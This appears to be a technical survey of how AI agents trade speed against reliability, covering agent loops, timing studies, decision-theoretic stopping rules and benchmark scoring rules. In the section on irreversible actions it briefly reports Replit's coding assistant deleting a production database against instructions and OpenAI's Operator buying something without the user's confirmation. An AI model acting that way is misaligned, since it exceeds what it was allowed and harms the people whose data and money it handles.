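# Speed and Reliability in Autonomous Agents: Evidence on the Tradeoff in Coding, Computer Use and Robotics

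## How agents spend time, and what counts as success

An autonomous agent is an AI system that pursues a task through a series of actions, in software or in the physical world, and observes the result of each. Some agents repair code, others operate a web browser or a whole desktop, and others move a robot. Nearly all of them could finish sooner by thinking for less time before acting, skipping a check or, in a robot's case, moving faster. The tradeoff between speed and reliability is how much more often an agent fails, or how much more harm it does when it fails, as a result of saving that time. Sometimes there is no tradeoff because speed and reliability improve together, and sometimes an agent fails because it is too slow.

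### The agent loop

Most software agents pair a large language model with a harness, the software around the model that passes it observations, carries out its actions and decides when a run ends. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness puts the user's instruction into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model may respond by requesting a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The harness then runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model replies with a message and no tool request, which ends the run.

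Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, *How Claude Code works*, lists six steps the agent is likely to take when a programmer types "fix the failing tests": run the tests, read the error output, search for the relevant source files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. An agent trying to save time would skip the last step, which checks whether the edits worked.

Suppose someone asks a browser agent to buy a refundable train ticket for Friday. The agent takes a screenshot, the model picks an action, such as clicking the search box, and the harness performs it. The page changes, and the agent takes another screenshot. Here too, a hurried agent could skip a step by paying without first confirming that the fare is refundable.

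### Where the time goes

Task time is the wall-clock time from the instruction to the agent's last action, including the model's computation and everything the agent waits for. For coding, *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) is the best record of everyday use, covering about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers using Claude Code and Codex. An average request took 4.3 minutes, 8.8 model calls and 10.8 tool calls, though half of all requests finished within 38 seconds. Tools accounted for about 60% of the response time and the model for about 41% (the two overlap slightly). The 4% of tool calls that lasted longer than a minute made up 85% of the tool time.

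In the failing-tests example, the slow call is probably the test suite. *AgentCgroup* (2026) found that test runs took 73% of the time coding agents spent on shell commands with one model and 45% with another. Starting the agent and its isolated workspace took 31% to 48% of total task time.

In the web task, model calls and browser actions take up more even shares of the time. According to *Skim* (2026), browser tasks took 30 to 120 seconds, with a median of 4.7 seconds per model call and 6.6 seconds per browser action. At that pace, the ticket-buying agent repeats the loop about three to ten times.

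These proportions do not apply to other agents. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) puts the model's share at 71–98% of run time across its benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks). Two studies of desktop agents reached opposite results, although both used tasks from the OSWorld benchmark. In *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2026) timed two agents of the 2025 generation and found that calls to large models for planning, judging and reflection took 87% of the time in one and 97% in the other. Screenshots and mouse actions took very little. In *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that the simulated desktop took over 70% of the time.

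The agents' design explains part of this. The agents that Abhyankar and colleagues timed made several large-model calls at every step, and one of them drafted candidate actions in parallel and had a judge model choose among them. More generally, Chang and colleagues point out that a measured bottleneck depends on both the agent and its installation. The same agent looks limited by its model when the model is slow and by its tools when the sandbox is slow.

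*cua-speedrun* (2026) traces most of the environment delay in two widely used test set-ups to a fixed two-second sleep that the harness adds after every action. The pause lets the screen settle before the next screenshot, but it adds 100 seconds to a 50-step task whether or not the screen needs that long.

People also add delay. In manual mode, Claude Code needs the user's approval for every file edit and shell command. In auto mode it seldom does, because a second program screens most actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Zhu and colleagues could not isolate the time spent waiting for approvals, but they found that 18.6% of the elapsed time of Codex's tool calls fell outside tool execution, and they suspect that approvals account for the longest of those delays. The time between requests, when users were reading, thinking, typing or away from the desk, made up 92% of session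 time, or 64% when the researchers capped each gap at an hour.

### Four ways to be faster

A developer can serve the same model faster, switch to a smaller model, have the model reason less, or have the agent take fewer or bolder steps.

Faster serving means the same model produces the same kind of output sooner. *Making agents fast* (Alderson, 2026) splits a model's speed into the wait before the first token (a token is a fragment of text) and the number of tokens per second after that. Both depend on the hardware and how many other customers share it, so providers can sell speed as a "fast" tier or mode at a higher price. Faster serving need not reduce reliability, because the model's weights, prompt and amount of reasoning stay the same. Standard speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them, also leaves the distribution of outputs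 unchanged. Reliability may fall, however, if a provider substitutes a compressed copy of the model without telling customers.

Faster serving shortens only the model's part of a task. If the model accounts for a share *f* of task time and runs *s* times as fast, the whole task runs 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*) times as fast. Alderson gives the example of a task with 60 active seconds, 24 of them spent on the model. Doubling the model's speed saves 12 seconds, which makes the agent 1.25 times as fast. Specialised hardware now generates thousands of tokens per second, and *TomasuLLM* (2026) observes that builds, tests and service restarts have become the slow part of coding as a result.

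A smaller model usually answers faster and costs less, but it may choose worse actions, and retrying them can use up the time saved. *DragonCrawl* (2026) describes a system that tests mobile apps by operating them. Its first version used a small model that took about 1.5 seconds per call, and its second used GPT-4o, a larger model from 2024 that took about 2 seconds. The small model finished simple sequences in 5 minutes, compared with 6 for the larger one. On medium sequences it took 16 minutes, compared with 13, because its wrong actions forced retries. It never passed a complex sequence, even after three retries, while the larger model passed 89% of them. Both models are old now, but retries still add time in the same way.

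Reasoning effort controls how much a model thinks before it answers or acts. Turning it down can save more time than switching to any faster service tier. Alderson warns that a fast-tier model on maximum thinking will be far slower than a slow-tier model on low. But lowering the effort also changes what the model computes, and may remove thinking that would have caught an error. An obvious click needs little thought, while diagnosing an intermittent test failure may need a good deal.

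Many of the steps agents take are unnecessary and can be cut without harm. Abhyankar and colleagues had people work out the shortest practical route through all 369 OSWorld tasks, and even the best of 16 agents took 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps. Late steps also take longer than early ones because the prompt includes the history of all previous steps. They propose grouping actions that a single screenshot can support, so that an agent fills in three fields of a form before checking the screen again. This is safe if the form behaves as expected, but if the first entry opens a pop-up window, the next two go to the wrong place. Agents that take more risks to save time act on older screenshots, and the most extreme skip the final check.

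Products often combine these methods. OpenAI's Codex-Spark, for example, is a smaller model on faster hardware. A claim that "the fast version" is less reliable therefore means little unless we know what made it fast.

### Measuring success

The success rate is the share of attempts that reach the goal, whatever else happens along the way. By this measure, an agent that gets every test to pass but wipes a customer database has succeeded. The safe success rate counts only attempts that reach the goal with no recorded safety violation, so an attempt can still count if it causes a kind of harm the test doesn't check for. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) built much of this safety requirement into 507 simulated office tasks. An attempt passes only if the agent makes the right changes to the company's records and no others.

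Reliability means how dependably an agent behaves correctly across repeated runs and changed conditions, and how limited the harm is when it fails. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows from aviation and nuclear engineering and divides reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Two agents may both succeed 90% of the time, while one always fails on the same kind of task and the other fails at random. Users can learn not to give the first agent that kind of task, but they have to check everything the second one does. Rabanser and colleagues compute safety from the probability of a violation and its severity. They leave it out of their overall score because averaging would give too high a score to an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

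Two measures deal with repetition. For *k* attempts at a task, pass@k is the chance that at least one succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^k  and  pass^k = *p*^k.

If an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p* = 0.9 and tries it five times, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds (pass@5) is 1 − 0.1^5, or 99.999%, and the chance that all five succeed (pass^5) is 0.9^5, or about 59%. An agent that must do the task every weekday therefore has about a 41% chance of failing at least once in a given week.

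*Beyond pass@1* (2026) states that the formula for pass^k needs independent attempts with the same probability of success. A benchmark average rarely meets that condition, because tasks differ in difficulty. If an agent always solves nine tasks out of ten and never solves the tenth, its average is again 90%, but its pass@5 and pass^5 are also 90%, because repeating a task never changes the result. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) therefore computes each measure for each task before averaging.

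Skipping that step can produce a very large error. In the tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of single attempts. Raising that rate to the twentieth power predicts 20 successes out of 20 on about 0.03% of tasks, but the measured figure was 47.5%. Kimi-K3, a Chinese open-weight model, succeeded on 57.4% of single attempts but managed all 20 on only 17.6% of tasks. Besides difficulty, attempts can share a service outage or a badly worded instruction that makes them all fail, and one attempt may leave behind altered files that interfere with the next.

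Throughput is the number of successful tasks per unit of total time, including time spent on failures. For example, a careful agent that needs 10 minutes per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time completes an average of 5.4 tasks an hour. A hasty agent that needs 5 minutes and succeeds 60% of the time completes 7.2, but it also fails 4.8 times an hour, compared with 0.6 for the careful agent. Whether the higher throughput is worth it depends on how much harm a failure does. Both agents are on the Pareto frontier, the set of agents that no other agent beats on one measure without doing worse on another. A third agent that took 12 minutes and succeeded 85% of the time would not be on the frontier, because the careful agent is faster and succeeds more often.

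### Who is waiting, and what can be undone

A delay matters most when someone is waiting for the result. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes the attended case, in which a user asks for a like button, the agent reads the code, makes the edit, runs the tests and returns the result, and the user directs the next turn. If the agent takes two extra minutes, it uses two more minutes of the user's attention. Those minutes matter little when an agent works in the background, perhaps overnight, but if it stops at 2 a.m. to ask for permission, it may wait until nine for an answer.

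The person who waits for an agent is often also the person who checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues contrast coding assistants, whose output a human reviews before it takes effect, with unattended systems, whose output is the final action. An agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when unattended. Speed therefore matters less in background work, while mistakes matter more. But people sometimes wait for output that nobody checks, as when a customer waits impatiently for a chatbot to issue a refund that no employee will review.

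Agents' mistakes also differ in how easily they can be undone. Claude Code saves a copy of a file before editing it, so the user can go back, but the guide says that actions on remote databases, online services and live deployments "can't be checkpointed". An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects without unreasonable effort or expense, which depends partly on where the agent is working. For example, deleting a table is far more serious when there is no recent backup. Rabanser and colleagues cite cases in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database against instructions and OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

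Pass@k is also a less useful measure when actions can't be undone. A second attempt helps only if the first left things roughly unchanged and someone can tell that it failed. An agent that succeeds once in five tries at buying the train ticket might pay five times.

Several parties currently decide how much time an agent should spend to lower the chance of failure or harm. The company that trains the model shapes its habits and sets the default reasoning effort. The designer of the harness chooses when the agent pauses and which permission modes it has, and an employer may add further rules. The user can interrupt the agent or turn off its questions. During the run, the model itself determines whether to check again before acting. The person who benefits from a quick answer is not always the one harmed by a mistake, such as the owner of a damaged database.

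## When extra time is worth taking: the decision theory

An agent that has just edited a file can submit the work now or spend another minute checking it. Checking delays the result but may prevent a failure. Decision theory, the study of rational choice under uncertainty, offers a way to weigh the delay against the possible benefit. Statisticians, psychologists and AI researchers have each developed a version for their own problems.

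### The stopping rule

Suppose an agent works for a time *t* before it acts, and then succeeds with probability *p*(*t*). Success is worth *V*, failure causes a loss *L*, and each minute costs *c*. The expected value of acting at time *t* is

*U*(*t*) = *p*(*t*)*V* − (1 − *p*(*t*))*L* − *ct*.

To find the best time to act, differentiate with respect to *t* and set the result to zero:

*p*′(*t*)(*V* + *L*) = *c*.

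Here *p*′(*t*) is how much one more minute adds to the chance of success. Turning a failure into a success gains *V* and avoids *L*, so it is worth *V* + *L*. The expected benefit of another minute is therefore *p*′(*t*)(*V* + *L*), and its cost is *c*. The agent should keep working while the benefit exceeds the cost and act when the two are equal.

Whether an agent should keep working depends on how fast its chance of success is still rising, not how high it already is. It should stop at 60% if more time won't help. But if another minute would raise the chance from 99% to 99.1%, it should continue as long as success is worth more than 1,000 minutes of time.

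If *U*(*t*) is negative even at the best *t*, the agent should leave the task alone or hand it to someone else. For example, when a failure does nine times as much harm as a success does good, the agent should act only if its chance of success is above 90%, even if the time it spends does no harm.

The rule also assumes that each minute helps less than the one before, but debugging often doesn't work like that. An agent may read logs for ten minutes and learn nothing, then find the line that explains the crash. Its chance of success stays flat and then jumps, so an agent that looked only one minute ahead would give up too soon. The agent has to compare *U*(*t*) at later times as well.

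### A fast agent and a slow one

Suppose a fast agent takes 2 minutes and succeeds 85% of the time, while a slow one takes 6 minutes and succeeds 97% of the time. If a failure is obvious at once and does no harm, the user can run the agent again. An agent that succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt needs 1/*p* attempts on average. The fast agent is therefore the better choice, because it averages about 2.4 minutes per success (2/0.85) and the slow one about 6.2 (6/0.97).

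Now suppose the user runs the agent once and fixes any failure by hand, which takes *F* minutes. The expected total time is 2 + 0.15*F* minutes with the fast agent and 6 + 0.03*F* with the slow one. The slow agent saves time overall if *F* is more than 4/0.12, or about 33 minutes, because it spends 4 extra minutes on every task and prevents 12 failures per 100 tasks.

If the user cleans up after a failure and then reruns the same agent, the break-even is 26 minutes of cleanup, because redoing the task takes the other 7 minutes. The break-even for reviewing is also 26 minutes, because every failure wastes a review. Someone who spends longer than that checking each result should choose the slow agent even if failures do no harm.

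Retrying doesn't help with tasks the fast agent can never do. The agent would retry them forever, so a user who relies on retries needs to set a limit, after which a stronger agent or a person takes over.

Failures that the user doesn't notice right away change the answer more. Suppose a failure takes 5 minutes to fix if the user spots it at once, but 5 hours if the user finds it a week later, when other work depends on it. If the user initially misses one failure in ten, the average failure takes 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 300 = 34.5 minutes to fix, which is just enough to make the slow agent the better choice.

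Irreversible failures have a similar effect even when they are rare. If one failure in a hundred destroys 80 hours of work that wasn't backed up, that adds 48 minutes to the average time lost per failure. Retries make this worse because every failed attempt is another chance to destroy something.

So far an agent's minute has counted the same as a person's, which is reasonable if the user is waiting. When nobody is waiting, an agent's minute may matter only a tenth as much as a minute of a person's repair work, and the break-even falls from 33 minutes to about 3. An overnight agent should therefore be much more careful than one in a live session. During an outage, when each minute of delay might matter ten times as much as a minute of later repair, the break-even rises to more than five hours.

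Suppose the fast and slow agents are really one agent stopped at different times. Going from 2 minutes to 6 cuts its failure rate from 15% to 3%. Suppose also that every further 4 minutes cuts the rate fivefold again. Under the stopping rule, if succeeding rather than failing is worth an hour of the agent's time, the agent should work for about 5 minutes and accept a 4% failure rate. If it is worth ten hours, the agent should work for about 11 minutes and accept 0.4%. Raising the stakes tenfold therefore only roughly doubles the working time. But this depends on the failure rate continuing to fall. If it levels off at 3%, perhaps because the instructions are ambiguous, thinking beyond that point is wasted whatever the stakes, and the agent would do better to ask for clarification.

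### Gathering evidence until it is strong enough

An agent can decide whether to keep working based on what it has found so far, instead of fixing its working time in advance. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the theory for this kind of decision during the Second World War. *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding between 2 Courses of Action* (1945) describes a plan in which an investigator first sets an acceptable risk for each kind of wrong decision, then keeps collecting cases until the total evidence is strong enough to choose.

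The test uses a running score. After each observation, the investigator divides the observation's probability under the first hypothesis by its probability under the second, then multiplies the score by the result. The investigator stops sampling when the score rises above an upper limit or falls below a lower one.

Suppose a coding agent has tried to repair an intermittent bug that made a test fail half the time. Without the bug, the test always passes. A pass is therefore twice as likely if the repair worked as if it didn't, so each pass doubles the odds that it worked. Starting from even odds, the agent needs 4 passes in a row to be at least 90% sure, 7 to be 99% sure and 10 to be 99.9% sure. A single failure proves that the bug is still there, so an agent that stops at the first failure discovers a bad repair after about 2 runs on average, instead of always running the test 7 times.

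In 1948, Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average than Wald's. Their result doesn't determine how strong the evidence should be before one makes a decision. *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making* (Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, 2006) examines that question for people and animals making quick choices between two options. In a typical experiment, participants watch a cloud of dots, most moving at random, and judge whether the rest are drifting left or right. The standard model of such choices, the drift diffusion model, is a continuous version of Wald's test. Noisy evidence accumulates until it crosses a threshold, and a higher threshold makes decisions slower but more accurate.

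One way to set the threshold is to minimise a weighted sum of decision time and error rate, which is the same as maximising *U*(*t*) above, with *c* as the weight on time and *V* + *L* as the weight on errors. Another is to maximise the reward rate, the number of correct decisions per unit of time:

reward rate = (1 − *e*) / (*t* + *o* + *er*),

where *e* is the error rate, *t* the average decision time, *o* the fixed time that every trial takes and *r* the extra delay after an error. For an agent, this is throughput, with *o* as set-up time and *r* as repair time.

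Bogacz and colleagues prove that each criterion has a single best threshold. For the reward rate, the threshold depends on *o* and *r* only through their sum. The best threshold is therefore the same for a two-second pause after every trial as for a half-second pause plus a 1.5-second penalty for errors. So an agent with a long set-up should take more care over each attempt, even if its failures are easy to repair. This applies to many coding agents, which spend much of their task time starting up. As *o* and *r* both approach zero, so does the best threshold. Guessing at random then earns the most, because wrong guesses take no time and the participant can make as many as they like.

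The best decision time also depends on difficulty, and it is longest for choices of intermediate difficulty. Easy choices need little evidence, and when the dots carry no information, the best strategy is to guess immediately because waiting doesn't help. Under the reward-rate criterion, the longest decisions occur where about 18% of answers are wrong, and they take about a fifth as long as *o* and *r* combined. An agent should likewise save its effort for tasks where effort makes a difference. When a task is hopeless, however, the agent should stop and say so instead of guessing, because a wrong guess could do much more harm than the few seconds' delay it causes in the laboratory. For example, the agent might delete the wrong database and lose a company's records.

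Often an agent doesn't know at the start how hard a task is. *Overcoming Indecision by Changing the Decision Boundary* (Malhotra, Leslie and colleagues, 2017) cites findings that in many realistic situations the amount of evidence required for a decision should fall as time passes, because a long period without a clear answer suggests that the problem is hard and that further evidence will come slowly. After a while, then, an agent should stop working and give its best guess, or hand the task over if a mistake would be serious.

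### Which check to run next

Wald's investigator repeats one kind of observation, while a software agent can choose among rereading the instructions, running a test, searching the web and thinking about something else. *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1989) addresses this choice in programs that play board games. It treats every step of a search as a decision with its own benefits and drawbacks, like a move on the board. The value of a computation is the expected value of the action the program would choose after it, minus the expected value of the action it would choose now, minus the loss from the time the computation takes. The program repeatedly performs the computation with the highest value until none has a positive value, and then it moves.

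On this account, thinking is useful only if it might change what the agent does. The browser agent in the earlier example is about to buy a train ticket. It is 95% sure that the fare is refundable, and buying a non-refundable ticket by mistake would cost the user $40 on average. Reading the fare conditions would remove the doubt, so the check is worth 0.05 × $40 = $2, minus the value of the few seconds it takes. Checking whether the seat faces forwards is worth nothing if the user doesn't mind, however unsure the agent is.

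The method worked well in the board game Othello. Russell (1990), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, matched a program of this kind against a standard one that searched six moves deep. Both evaluated positions in the same way. The selective program won six of the eight games and examined about 76,000 positions, compared with its opponent's 4.6 million. Eight games are too few to show that it played better, but the roughly sixtyfold reduction in positions examined is too large to be chance.

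To keep the calculation manageable, Russell and Wefald valued each computation as if it were the last one before the move, and they showed that this assumption fails in general. It fails for the intermittent test, where an agent that won't submit a repair until it is 99% sure starts at 50% and reaches only 67% after one pass. Since one run can't justify submitting, its value appears to be zero, although seven runs together may be well worth the time. In *Selecting Computations*, Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014) proved that a program that looks only one step ahead never continues when the best possible policy would stop. However, it often stops too early.

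Hay and colleagues also found that the average number of computations under the best policy is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. For the train ticket, perfect information is worth $2, so if each check costs 10 cents, the agent should make no more than 20 on average. It may be right to make more on a particular occasion. If the evidence stays evenly balanced, one more check can still be worth 10 cents after the agent has spent over $2, because it can't recover what it has already spent.

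Working out the value of each computation also takes time. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, argue that a perfect calculation is seldom useful because deciding how long to think is often harder than the original problem. They propose that designers instead look for the program that performs best overall on a given machine and in a given environment. An agent with a simple fixed habit, such as always running the tests before submitting, may therefore do better than one that decides each time whether to run them. A model can also learn when to think. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) trains for this by including the value of computation in the reward.

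### When the goal may become unreachable

An agent's task usually takes many actions, and an early mistake can make success impossible. The standard model for long tasks in planning research is the stochastic shortest path problem. Each action has a cost, such as the time it takes, and an uncertain result. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation, and the aim is to find one that reaches the goal at the lowest expected cost.

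The model assumes that at least one policy always reaches the goal eventually. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) covers the case where this is false. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the general mathematical model of such step-by-step choices.) A dead end is a situation from which no policy can reach the goal. A robot at the bottom of a staircase it can't climb is in one, and so is a coding agent that has deleted the only copy of the data it was supposed to convert. Time keeps accumulating in a dead end without limit, so any policy with a chance of ending there has an infinite expected time. A policy that fails on 1% of runs then has the same expected time as one that fails on 99%, and minimising expected time gives no reason to prefer the first.

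Measures of speed that ignore failures favor unreliable agents. If timing stops when an agent fails, the fastest policy is to fail immediately. If the average time includes only successful runs, a reckless agent that occasionally succeeds very fast scores better than a slower, reliable one.

The simplest of three common fixes is to set a finite penalty *D* for failure and minimise the total. Kolobov and colleagues give the example of someone with a ticket to a concert in another city that evening. A private jet would almost certainly arrive in time, while a cheap connecting flight might not. The cheap flight still makes sense, because missing the concert costs only the price of the ticket.

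They add that an agent should be able to accept a penalty *D* and give up whenever continuing would be at least as bad. Otherwise a situation with a small chance of success can be rated worse than a dead end. Software agents also need separate penalties for handing a task back untouched and for wrecking it, because wrecking it is much worse. A single penalty for both would make an agent either too slow to quit or too willing to take risks.

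Some planners still use finite penalties for failure. The robot planner in *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* (2026) has a known penalty for driving into a moving obstacle and another for running out of time. The weakness of this approach is that it controls the success rate only indirectly. Kolobov and colleagues describe a choice between an action that costs 1 and reaches the goal half the time and an action that costs 3 and always reaches it. With a failure penalty of *D* = 4, both have an expected cost of 3, so the planner rates them equally. With a slightly lower penalty, it chooses the action that succeeds only half the time.

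The strictest repair is for the planner to find the policies with the highest chance of reaching the goal and use time only to choose among those. Kolobov and colleagues propose this for cases like an ascent of Mount Everest, where the climbers would accept no price for their lives. The drawback is that any gain in the chance of success, however small, justifies any delay. Suppose a third agent takes an hour and succeeds 98% of the time, compared with 6 minutes and 97% for the slow agent. Under this rule, the planner always selects the hour-long agent. With a finite penalty for failure, it would do so only if the penalty were greater than 5,400 minutes, or 90 hours.

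In the problems Kolobov and colleagues study, the two approaches agree once *D* is large enough. The researchers know of no principled way to find that level in advance, though they say it is usually easy to guess. On 21 test problems, setting *D* to 500 gave the same policies as putting success first and took at most a tenth of the computing time.

The remaining fix is to cap the probability of failure and minimise time within that cap. *Robust Combination of Local Controllers* (2013) applies this to a mobile robot. The shortest path around a corner almost touches the wall, so the planner considers only paths whose overall chance of success is above a chosen minimum and looks for the shortest one. In our example, the fast agent is the best choice under a 20% cap and the slow one under a 5% cap, while a 1% cap rules out all three.

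*A Fully Polynomial Time Approximation Scheme for Constrained MDPs* (2022) calls the cap a risk budget and applies it to the whole plan. The steps share the budget, so if an agent takes 50 equally risky steps under a 1% cap, each can have only about a 0.02% chance of going wrong. A cap is easy to state and audit, but a planner will use up the whole allowance to save one second. A cap also treats a wasted afternoon and a destroyed database as the same failure unless each has its own cap. Even when every task stays within its cap, risk accumulates over a long period of use. An agent with a 1% chance of failure on every task has a 63% chance of at least one failure in 100 independent tasks.

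### The missing numbers

All of these methods need values for *p*(*t*), *L* and *c*, which the theory doesn't provide. Average success rates at two settings don't show how much another minute would help on a particular task, and even the averages are hard to measure. Suppose the 85% and 97% figures came from 100 attempts by each agent. The true difference could plausibly be from about 4 to 20 percentage points, so the break-even could be anywhere from 20 to 95 minutes. *p*(*t*) also changes whenever a company releases a new model or a developer changes the harness.

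The loss *L* is even harder to estimate, because rare disasters may account for most of it. An agent that completes 3,000 runs without a disaster could still have a true disaster rate of one in 1,000. People can learn a good threshold in laboratory tasks through trial and error, but Bogacz and colleagues describe an experiment in which this took hundreds of trials. That many trials would be unacceptable where an error can delete a database. The loss also depends on facts the agent may not know, such as the date of the last backup.

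When a single user is waiting, the cost of time, *c*, is the easiest of the three to estimate, but it is the hardest to set for a product with millions of users. Benchmarks often replace it with a time limit, and training methods with a time penalty or a discount on later rewards. Their designers still have to choose the size of that limit, penalty or discount, usually without knowing who will be waiting.

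## How benchmarks weigh speed against success

Anyone who ranks agents has to decide how many successes to give up to save a minute. A benchmark's scoring rule sets this tradeoff, even if its designers never discussed time.

### Three agents under five rules

Agent A succeeds on 60% of tasks and takes 1 minute on each. B succeeds on 80% and takes 3 minutes, and C succeeds on 95% and takes 10. Each agent takes the same time whether it succeeds or fails.

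| Scoring rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 60% | 80% | 95% | C |
| Success rate with a 5-minute limit | 60% | 80% | 0% | B |
| Throughput (successes per hour) | 36 | 16 | 5.7 | A |
| Mean time of successful runs | 1 min | 3 min | 10 min | A |
| Mean time per task if each failure costs 30 minutes | 13 min | 9 min | 11.5 min | B |

Success rate alone gives no weight to time, so C wins and would still win if it took ten hours per task.

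Under a hard limit, a task solved at any time before the deadline gets the same score, and a task solved late counts as a failure. With a 5-minute limit, C scores zero, although it would have solved nearly every task with five more minutes. The winner therefore depends on the limit. A wins if the limit is at least 1 minute but under 3, B if it is at least 3 but under 10, and C if it is 10 or more.

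Throughput counts failures only as lost time, so A's 24 failures an hour carry no other penalty. B takes two minutes longer per task than A, and A completes another 1.2 tasks on average in that time, so B's higher success rate can't make up for its slowness. Measuring agents by throughput is reasonable when there is an endless supply of tasks and failures do no harm.

The mean time of successful runs ignores failures altogether, so A wins again, although it fails more often than B or C.

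The last rule adds a time penalty for the damage each failure causes. A would win if the penalty were less than 10 minutes per failure, and C would win if it were more than about 47 minutes.

### Timeouts in coding tests

Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which agents do software and systems work by typing commands in a terminal, has gone from tight time limits to very loose ones. In September 2025, most of its tasks had a 5-minute limit. The company OpenBlock Labs submitted an agent that seemed to take first place, but it had set every task's limit to 30 minutes, giving the agent extra time on 75 of the 80 tasks. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) compares this to giving a student extra time in an exam. The organisers took the score down until the company resubmitted the agent with the correct limits, when it came first again.

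Later versions of Terminal-Bench had longer time limits. In version 2.1, they range from 10 minutes to 3 hours 20 minutes depending on the task, according to *A^2E* (2026). Task writers had based the limits on their own use of time and memory, and some were too tight. Terminal-Bench's version 2.1 release notes (2026) identify eight of the 89 tasks in which at least one valid solution couldn't consistently finish with the resources allowed.

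Version 2.1 fixed those tasks, but time still affected the scores. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that over half of the failed attempts had run out of time. They also gave some agents longer limits, which closed a gap of about 20 percentage points between GPT-5.4's scores in two harnesses. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. A reader of the original scores might have concluded that the higher-scoring harness was better at solving problems, when it was mostly faster.

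An agent's measured speed depends partly on conditions outside the agent. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) points out that slow or erratic responses from the model's provider use up the time allowed, as do repeated calls after errors. Running several tasks at once also splits the network connection, which slows the software downloads that nearly every task needs. Relaxing the time and memory limits raised success on a single attempt by 5 to 10 points.

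A separate benchmark, *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), has a three-hour limit and counts steps as well as minutes. Tencent's Hy4 model needed a median of 58 steps to solve a task, compared with 68 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But Hy4 took so long over each step that it typically completed fewer than 80 in three hours, and it ran out of time on tasks that needed more. Hy4 would probably score higher on faster hardware, even if it made the same decisions.

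A hard time limit can also make useful work look harmful. In *JevSpawn* (2026), an agent played the number puzzle 2048. Without a deadline, raising its allowance from 36 rounds to 108 increased its average score from 315 to 1,102. With a 300-second deadline and no reward for late runs, 85% of the 108-round runs were late and the average score was 125.

Terminal-Bench has since moved close to measuring only success. Version 3.0, released in July 2026, tells the agent how long it has. For version 4.0, released in August, Terminal-Bench ran the tasks with far more time, memory and processing power than they needed, then chose settings that didn't affect the scores. Every task now has an 8-hour limit, which the strongest models rarely or never reach.

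With so much time available, developers have little reason to submit a fast configuration. The leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, which covers models released up to late September 2026, lists success rates, tokens and costs but no task times. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 64.8%. Fifteen of the 23 entries used the "max" effort setting, so the table doesn't show how well those models do at the lower settings someone waiting for an answer might choose.

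Agents also waste time that a success rate doesn't measure. Terminal-Bench (2026) reports that, in a companion set of challenges with no time limits, agents ran a full test suite, which can take well over 20 minutes, when a handful of tests would have covered the change.

### Robots that score higher by moving faster

A time limit can make a robot look more capable when it has only sped up. In *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the same policy (the trained model that turns camera images into movements) at several speeds on RoboLab, a simulated benchmark of 120 tasks such as stacking and moving objects. An attempt fails if it exceeds the task's time limit. The policy succeeded in 46.2% of attempts at normal speed and 53.3% at 1.9 times that speed. Playing every movement faster adds no skill, so the success rate probably rose because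 more attempts finished before the limit.

Moon and colleagues therefore compare policies at the same speed. Their policy, trained on demonstrations with adjusted timing, beat the sped-up original policy by an average of 4.9 points. Comparing its best result with the original at normal speed would have given a difference of 14.6 points, much of it due to the time limit.

They also report "throughput with regret", a measure from earlier work in which failures lower the score. Their figures fit a rule that adds 1/*t* for a success in time *t* and subtracts 1/*T* for a failure, where *T* is the time limit. A policy that folded a towel in only 4 of 30 attempts scored −4.02 per minute, while ordinary throughput can't go below zero. But the penalty is mild. With a 10-minute limit, agent A in the earlier example would still score 0.56 per minute, more than twice B's 0.25. A rule like this is far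 too lenient for a robot that might break something when it fails.

### Step caps and waits in desktop tests

Tests of desktop agents often limit steps instead of minutes. Snorkel AI lists OSWorld 2.0 scores as the share of the benchmark's 108 long computer tasks that an agent completes within 500 steps. *OS-Omni* (2026), which covers several operating systems, allows 300 steps for a task on one platform and 300 to 650 for a task that spans devices. Each step times out after two or three minutes so that a hung call can't block the run, but the whole run has no time limit. An agent that used every step and the longest timeout could spend 15 hours on a single-platform task.

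Under a step cap, an agent that thinks for two minutes before each click gets the same score as one that makes the same clicks after two seconds. This keeps hardware speed out of the score, but it favors agents that put more thought into each step. Developers apply the caps differently. The agent in *Surfer 2* (2025) had a 100-step limit on the original OSWorld, but when it reached the limit, the harness cleared its memory and let it continue from where it was.

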